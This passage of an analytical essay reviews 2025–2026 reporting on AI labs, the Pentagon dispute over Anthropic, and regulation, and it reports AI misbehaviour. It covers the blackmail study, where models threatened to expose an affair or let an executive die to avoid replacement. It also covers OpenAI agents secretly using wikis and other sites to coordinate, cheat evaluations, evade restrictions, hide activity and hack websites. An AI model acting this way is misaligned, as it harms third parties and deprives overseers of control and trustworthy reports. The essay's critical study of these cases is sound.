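3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, starting with agreements that suit everybody, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

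Anthropic took the first step immediately and on its own. The evaluators would have the same access as its internal risk teams and could publish their findings without its editorial control. This is a real concession, and outsiders will be able to see whether the company keeps its word. The other two steps do much more to slow anything down, but they depend on competitors and governments.

Altman and Musk supported the Anthropic CEO's call for slower AI development, but it was unclear how far the companies would go, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026). Altman said OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators. About two weeks later, news broke that OpenAI had fired its technical contact with METR. The three dismissed employees feared that OpenAI would use their case to justify giving outside auditors less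 access.

The labs also kept releasing products. On 22 September Fortune ran a story by Forlini and Nolan on competing releases from OpenAI and Anthropic, under a headline that began "What AI slowdown?" The jibe is fair, but the releases don't prove that Amodei was insincere. He had asked for a coordinated slowdown, and a lab that stopped alone would mostly lose customers to the others. But every lab can give the same reason for continuing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written on 6 September that racing towards AI that improves itself was risky and that he favoured both voluntary steps and binding rules, yet OpenAI was already training its next model.

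Eighteen months earlier, Nolan had covered a similar warning about races between countries. On 6 March 2025, Nolan (2025) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'* that Schmidt and two others had argued that a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence could backfire. The others were Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. They were responding to a November 2024 proposal by a congressional commission for such a project, and the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, was calling the AI race the "new Manhattan Project", according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against Manhattan Project style super intelligent AI race* (2025).

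The three authors compared superintelligence with nuclear weapons, which countries don't try to monopolize. The comparison is useful because a government that sees a rival nearing a decisive advantage has a strong reason to interfere. It also shows a gap in Amodei's plan, because labs in democratic countries could agree to slow down and still face pressure from governments that want to win.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

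The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had already demanded in February 2026 that Anthropic remove two restrictions on military use of Claude, one on mass surveillance of Americans and the other on fully autonomous weapons. It wanted Anthropic to allow Claude to be used for "any lawful purpose" and gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree.

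*The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'* (Nolan, 2026) lists three government threats against Anthropic. The company could lose a $200 million contract. The government could label it a "supply-chain risk", which would bar companies that do business with the military from using its technology. The government could also invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel Anthropic to hand over an unrestricted Claude. Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and another treated Claude as essential to it.

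Amodei made a practical case on weapons, writing that frontier models were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and could not exercise the judgement of trained troops. On surveillance, he argued that AI can now combine harmless-looking data, such as a person's location records, browsing history and social contacts, into a detailed portrait, and can do this for the whole population. If he is right, a promise to stay within the law offers limited protection, because lawmakers wrote much of the law before anyone could do this easily.

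The Pentagon said it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or taking humans out of targeting decisions. Its under-secretary Emil Michael, whose insults appear in the headline, wrote that the department would always follow the law but would "not bend to whims of any one for-profit tech company", as quoted by The Free Press Journal. The principle that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how an army fights is reasonable. It would justify taking the contract elsewhere, but it is much harder to see how it justifies punishing a supplier for declining the terms.

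Nolan's February article gives more space to Anthropic's side. The department did not immediately respond to Fortune, so its case came from public statements and posts on X. Both outside academics Nolan quoted, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence and Lawrence Lessig of Harvard, favoured Anthropic. Nolan did identify the likely crux, which was how each side would define "autonomous" and "surveillance" in practice.

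When Anthropic refused, the administration cancelled the company's government contracts and applied the supply-chain label, which it had previously used only on foreign companies. Within hours OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal, apparently on terms Anthropic had rejected, although Altman had told staff he would seek the same two limits. On 3 March Fortune published Nolan's report that Altman was renegotiating what he called an "opportunistic and sloppy" deal. Three days later Amodei had to apologise for a leaked memo that called OpenAI's staff "gullible".

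Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that more than 30 employees of Anthropic's rivals, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had filed a brief supporting the company. Nearly 900 people at Google and OpenAI had also signed an open letter urging their employers to refuse the same uses. Microsoft and 22 former senior military officials filed briefs too, according to The Decoder. Microsoft had a commercial motive, since it had built Anthropic's models into its military products. The support from Dean and the other employees is more telling because they were defending a competitor.

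The dispute led to another departure when Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, resigned over the company's Pentagon deal. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". Unlike most resignation statements, hers addressed a specific contract and decision.

### Who should regulate AI

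In the newsletter of 17 September, Nolan described a "culture war" in which Amodei and Altman wanted common safety standards, while Zuckerberg and Huang saw no need for new rules. Zuckerberg argued that the market would discipline careless companies, because people won't use agents that misbehave and a lab whose systems cause harm will face serious liability. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on security and safety.

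The argument is plausible for harm to a company's own customers but weaker for harm to everyone else. Hugging Face didn't choose to let OpenAI's agents into its servers and couldn't have protected itself by switching to another chatbot. Liability may help in such cases, but only afterwards and only if the damage is small enough for the company responsible to pay.

Cohere attacked Amodei's plan for a different reason. It said that exempting a few big labs from antitrust law so they could agree on safety rules could create "a cartel by any other name". Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, instead proposed mandatory transparency, independent tests matched to what a system can do, and checks by people without conflicts of interest. The objection is a good one, since Amodei's second step does ask competitors to agree on limits to their own progress. But it is about who should write the rules, and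 Gomez's alternative would also require rules.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested an industry-funded standards body modelled partly on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Nolan cited a Wall Street Journal report that Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk had each contacted Trump in August to oppose it. They worried that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would dominate the body, and Trump did not take up the proposal. Musk's later support for Amodei's call need not contradict his opposition to the body, since he could want slower development without trusting three competitors to supervise it.

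Trump chose a voluntary agreement, which he signed at the White House on 29 September with Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Duball gives its formal name as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Nolan covered it in the 1 October newsletter, under a headline about the companies' promise "to police themselves".

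The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to test them, and create a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the text left room for turning these steps into law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding", so for now a company that ignored it would risk little more than embarrassment. The auditors resemble the evaluators in Amodei's first step, but Amodei had promised that the evaluators could publish their findings, while the accord sends the auditors' reports to the company's own board.

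Rugaber and colleagues reported that Trump also suggested a committee of about ten people to monitor the effort, and said he would consult the industry before choosing someone to oversee the agreement. The companies could therefore influence who supervises them, much as Cohere had feared they would influence how the rules were written.

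## Stories built on studies and recorded harm: AI behaviour, jobs and chatbots

Experiments can test some of the fears that drive researchers out of AI labs. In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment that placed 16 leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers in situations where they could achieve their goals only by behaving badly. Nolan (2025) covered the results on 23 June in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*.

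### The blackmail study

Anthropic had already described the main scenario in the system card for Claude Opus 4. Researchers placed the model inside a fictional company and gave it access to internal emails. The emails revealed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The researchers encouraged the model to consider the long-term consequences of its response. They left it two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail, and it usually threatened to expose the affair.

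Other companies' models also resorted to blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 79%. Nolan called 79% the lowest rate, but VentureBeat gave a range of 65% to 96% for the same study, so 79% was probably the lowest only among the five models in Nolan's article.

In a more extreme version, the models could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Most did so when they faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the executive's. Anthropic called this setup "extremely contrived".

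The researchers acknowledged that the whole study was limited because they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", while real workplaces usually offer other options. The 96% is the rate at which a model chose harm when the only alternative was to fail. It doesn't measure how often Claude would blackmail staff at a real company, and that rate could be zero.

The similarity between the models is more informative. Anthropic argued that it pointed to a general risk rather than a quirk of one company's methods. That is plausible, although a scenario that pushes hard enough towards blackmail would produce similar behaviour in every model. Anthropic also wrote that the models had "calculated" harm as "the optimal path", which is less impressive given that the researchers had removed most of the other options.

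Fortune's headline conveyed only some of this. It attributed the finding to Anthropic, included the words "up to", and specified that the model's goals or existence had been threatened, but it left out that the company was imaginary and the choices were restricted. A reader who saw only the headline could easily take 96% for a rate in ordinary use, especially as Fortune had already run a headline about AI search engines being "confidently wrong more than half the time", a figure about a task people actually use AI for. The summary at the top of the blackmail article corrected the impression, and Nolan quoted the researchers' caveats at length.

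Peter Salib was less careful than Nolan when he wrote in Lawfare the following month that "essentially every AI model tested" was willing to attempt blackmail, espionage "and even murder". Nolan had written that a majority of models took the lethal option, and only in the constructed scenario.

### A model that noticed the test

In October 2025 Fortune reported that a new Claude model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could recognise when someone was testing it, which further complicates such experiments. Anthropic reported in its system card that the model voiced this suspicion in roughly 13% of conversations in one set of automated tests.

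A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual because the testers seem to want good behaviour, or worse if it treats an obviously invented story as a game. Either way, the result is a poorer guide to how the model behaves with real customers. Recognising a test isn't sinister in itself, since many human readers would also be suspicious of a fictional company whose emails reveal an affair at just the right moment.

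By September 2026, it had become harder to tell when a model suspects it is being tested. Researchers detect this largely by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, reported that OpenAI's evaluations of its new Astra model found a "substantial decline" in how much researchers can learn about potential misbehaviour from the chain of thought. If they can learn less from it, finding few remarks about being tested is less reassuring.

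The blackmail rates are for models that the labs have since replaced. None of the incidents Nolan reported in the summer and autumn of 2026 involved blackmail or a model trying to avoid replacement. But evidence from outside the laboratory now supports the study's broader idea that a model may break rules when it can't otherwise reach its goal.

### The German wiki

Sydney Von Arx, chief executive of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a quantitative trader turned AI researcher, spent part of August 2026 searching the internet for AI agents doing things nobody had authorised. Late in the month they found thousands of messages on DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers. They shared their report with Reuters, where Seetharaman and Satter broke the story on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this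 spring*.

The agents had begun using the wiki as a message board in May. OpenAI had allowed them to read the site but not to write on it, according to Benton (2026) at Euronews. They exchanged tips on cheating in OpenAI's evaluation tasks, getting past the company's restrictions and hiding what they were doing. When the site's moderator started deleting pages in June, the agents made backups. The researchers counted more than 15,000 edits, and later reports put the number of posts at about 18,000.

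At first the link to OpenAI was circumstantial. About half the accounts had names suggesting a connection, such as "OpenAIResearcher", much of the traffic came from Microsoft servers that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees repeatedly visited the site afterwards. The employees' visits were the strongest evidence, because anyone can choose a username and many companies rent Microsoft's servers. OpenAI then confirmed the agents were its own.

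The researchers also found signs that agents had tried to tamper with the site, not just post on it. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called this a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputed. Maurice Chiodo, of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought the messages resembled the work of an "underground network". He said the greatest danger from advanced AI might come from "vast colluding swarms of semi-intelligent AI" rather than one superintelligent system. The wiki shows that agents can cooperate against their developer's wishes, but they were mostly cooperating to cheat in tests, which is far from the danger Chiodo describes.

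### What OpenAI disclosed, and to whom

Nolan's 7 September article credited Reuters with the discovery and focused on OpenAI's silence. The company had acknowledged the incident only after Reuters reported it, and its statement did not give the date OpenAI learned of it. Reuters' sources said officials had known for weeks.

Nolan went further than Reuters on one point, writing that unnamed OpenAI employees had described pressure from executives to keep quiet. The Reuters story of 4 September cites "people familiar with the matter", who may not have been employees. They said that officials had kept the incident secret and that some people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. That is serious, but it isn't the same as executives pressuring staff to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

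In its defence, OpenAI said it regarded the wiki incident as misalignment like other cases it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* took this argument seriously. The Hugging Face attack was a security breach at another company, and OpenAI followed the usual procedures for a breach, but it saw the wiki incident as more like a research finding. The two cases do differ, but the wiki also belonged to someone else, and its moderator had to clean up after the agents.

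Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far, including SB 53, would not cover these events. He wanted legislators to extend them because "voluntary disclosure has its limits". After the Hugging Face attack, Democratic members of Congress Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company had refused to answer.

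OpenAI did report the wiki incident to the European Commission, which confirmed that it had received the report but would not say when. Nolan contrasted this with the situation in America, and wrote that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two.

The European duty is weaker than it sounds. Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay", and the specific deadlines come from a code of practice that OpenAI signed. The Next Web listed two of them: five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category well. The reports also go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, not to the public, so even a prompt report would not have told the wiki's users what was happening. Members of the European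 Parliament responded by urging the AI Office to "use its new powers" instead of relying on companies to report on themselves.

On 16 September, OpenAI kept its promise to write a standard by publishing *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. It also introduced an internal process for reporting safety problems, according to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. This is better than waiting for Reuters to ask about an incident, but the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI still decides which cases are worth publishing.

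### More websites

Once people knew what to look for, they found more sites that OpenAI's rogue agents had used. On 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman cited six independent sets of investigators in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. The same day, Nolan (2026) reported on at least 12 more sites in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, drawing on research by the Nightingale group and others.

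Agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help each other with tasks. They traded more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a problem involving cancer statistics in Iowa, and requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times. In a more serious case, the researcher Kenneth DeGraff found that agents had used other people's access credentials to collect data from an FBI crime statistics site. The data was public, and the researchers stressed that the agents "did not hack a private FBI database".

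Nolan wrote that the researchers thought these agents were a different group from the ones that attacked Hugging Face, because these already had permission to use the web and had no sandbox to escape. The article wrongly dates the Hugging Face attack to August instead of July.

Kahn and Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, reported more serious findings on 24 September. Transluce, a nonprofit that researches AI oversight, had found attacks on two Australian government bodies, the data platform Data USA and the University of New Mexico's digital library. It directly connected the attacks on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and Data USA to the agents behind the Hugging Face breach. Australia's government had just announced that in June OpenAI's agents had also broken into an agency that holds the country's Medicare data.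 The agents had accessed non-public information, and OpenAI did not tell the government until 10 September.

Transluce said the agents had been doing "ordinary data retrieval tasks" and turned to hacking when they couldn't find what they needed on public pages. Nobody had asked them to hack anything, which undermines the common excuse that hacking is just what hacking models do. That excuse could be made in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI had been testing its agents' hacking skills and they used one of the company's own file-sharing services to coordinate, first to cheat on the test and then to attack.

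Transluce had "strong evidence" of attempted hacking as far back as March and weaker evidence from November 2025. It also found signs of similar activity until at least 16 September and perhaps the 20th, including failed attempts to break into a cryptocurrency exchange. OpenAI had announced stricter controls on 18 August, so if the September activity came from its agents, the controls had not fully worked. Kahn and Nolan made this point cautiously, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to them.

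A week later, the security startup Asymmetric published a study covering March to 20 September. Smalley (2026) reported in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that Asymmetric had found OpenAI's agents had taken data from 55 websites, including those of the Mayo Clinic and the International Energy Agency. Most of the data was public. The matching period makes Transluce's account more credible, but Asymmetric began its study only days before publishing it, in response to the news, and may have relied on some of the same traces.

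Nolan's August newsletter reported that the labs were better at noticing bad behaviour than at stopping it, but outsiders revealed most of what the public now knows about these agents.

### Jobs

In August 2025, Fortune ran articles on graduates losing entry-level openings to AI. On 2 October, its newsletter carried the headline "The AI jobs apocalypse is not yet upon us". Two studies from those months show how the articles and the headline could both be right.

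In August 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which used records from ADP, America's largest payroll company. They found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed work. This estimate allowed for troubles at particular firms. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

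In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, published on 1 October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale and the Brookings Institution measured how quickly the mix of occupations across the whole American workforce was changing. In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix had shifted only slightly faster than it did when the internet arrived, and some of that shift had started before ChatGPT existed.

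Workers in their early twenties in occupations exposed to AI are a small part of the workforce, so a 13% relative decline among them barely shows in national figures. Employers can also reduce junior staff without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who leave. A graduate could therefore struggle to find a first programming job while the overall labour market looked normal.

Whether AI caused the graduates' trouble is less clear. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Both could have contributed. The Stanford economists found the same pattern when they excluded technology firms, which weakens the overhiring explanation but doesn't rule out others. The headline's "not yet" was also apt, because both studies describe the labour market of mid-2025, before AI agents could do most of what they did in 2026.

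Nolan returned to the subject in the newsletter of 10 September 2026, which Fortune introduced as covering Anthropic research on "three wildly different futures for the AI economy". Such scenarios help people plan, but they are not evidence of which future will happen. Anthropic also sells the technology whose effects it was describing. Still, its decision to present three scenarios suggests it was not confident that its products would leave office work unchanged.

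### Chatbots and young users

On 20 March 2025 Fortune published Nolan's story about Megan Garcia, who was suing Google and Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He died in February 2024 after spending months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, which let users create chatbots with the personality of their choice. Garcia had found AI versions of him on the site.

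Anyone with an account could check the story's claim that the site hosted imitations of a dead boy. The story also contains an allegation that the site's chatbots contributed to his death, which is far harder to prove because it depends on what he would have done without them.

A federal judge let most of Garcia's lawsuit proceed in May 2025. The ruling meant that her claims were legally plausible, but it did not establish that they were true. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with her in January 2026, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot caused the death. The agreement is not an admission that it did, because companies settle both weak and strong cases to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

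On 14 September 2025, Fortune covered regulators' response to chatbots' harm to young users. Three days earlier, the US Federal Trade Commission had ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they assess the risks their chatbots pose to children. The orders were requests for information and contained no accusations of lawbreaking. In October, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

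In her newsletter of 12 May 2026, Nolan widened the subject to people of all ages. Fortune gave it the headline "Chatbots are becoming mental health tools before they are ready". There is good evidence for the first part of that claim, that chatbots are becoming mental health tools. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

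Such a number shows only that many people in crisis talk to chatbots, not that the chatbots made them worse. Someone who is already desperate may turn to ChatGPT because it is free and available at three in the morning. To test whether chatbots make people worse, researchers would need to follow people from before they started using one, or assign some to use one and others not to. Individual transcripts can still reveal dangerous answers, and a company can fix those without waiting for such a study.

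Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The assets for sale included users' private conversations, and 42 state attorneys general objected, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI said the sale would include adult users' data but not the accounts or data of under-18s.
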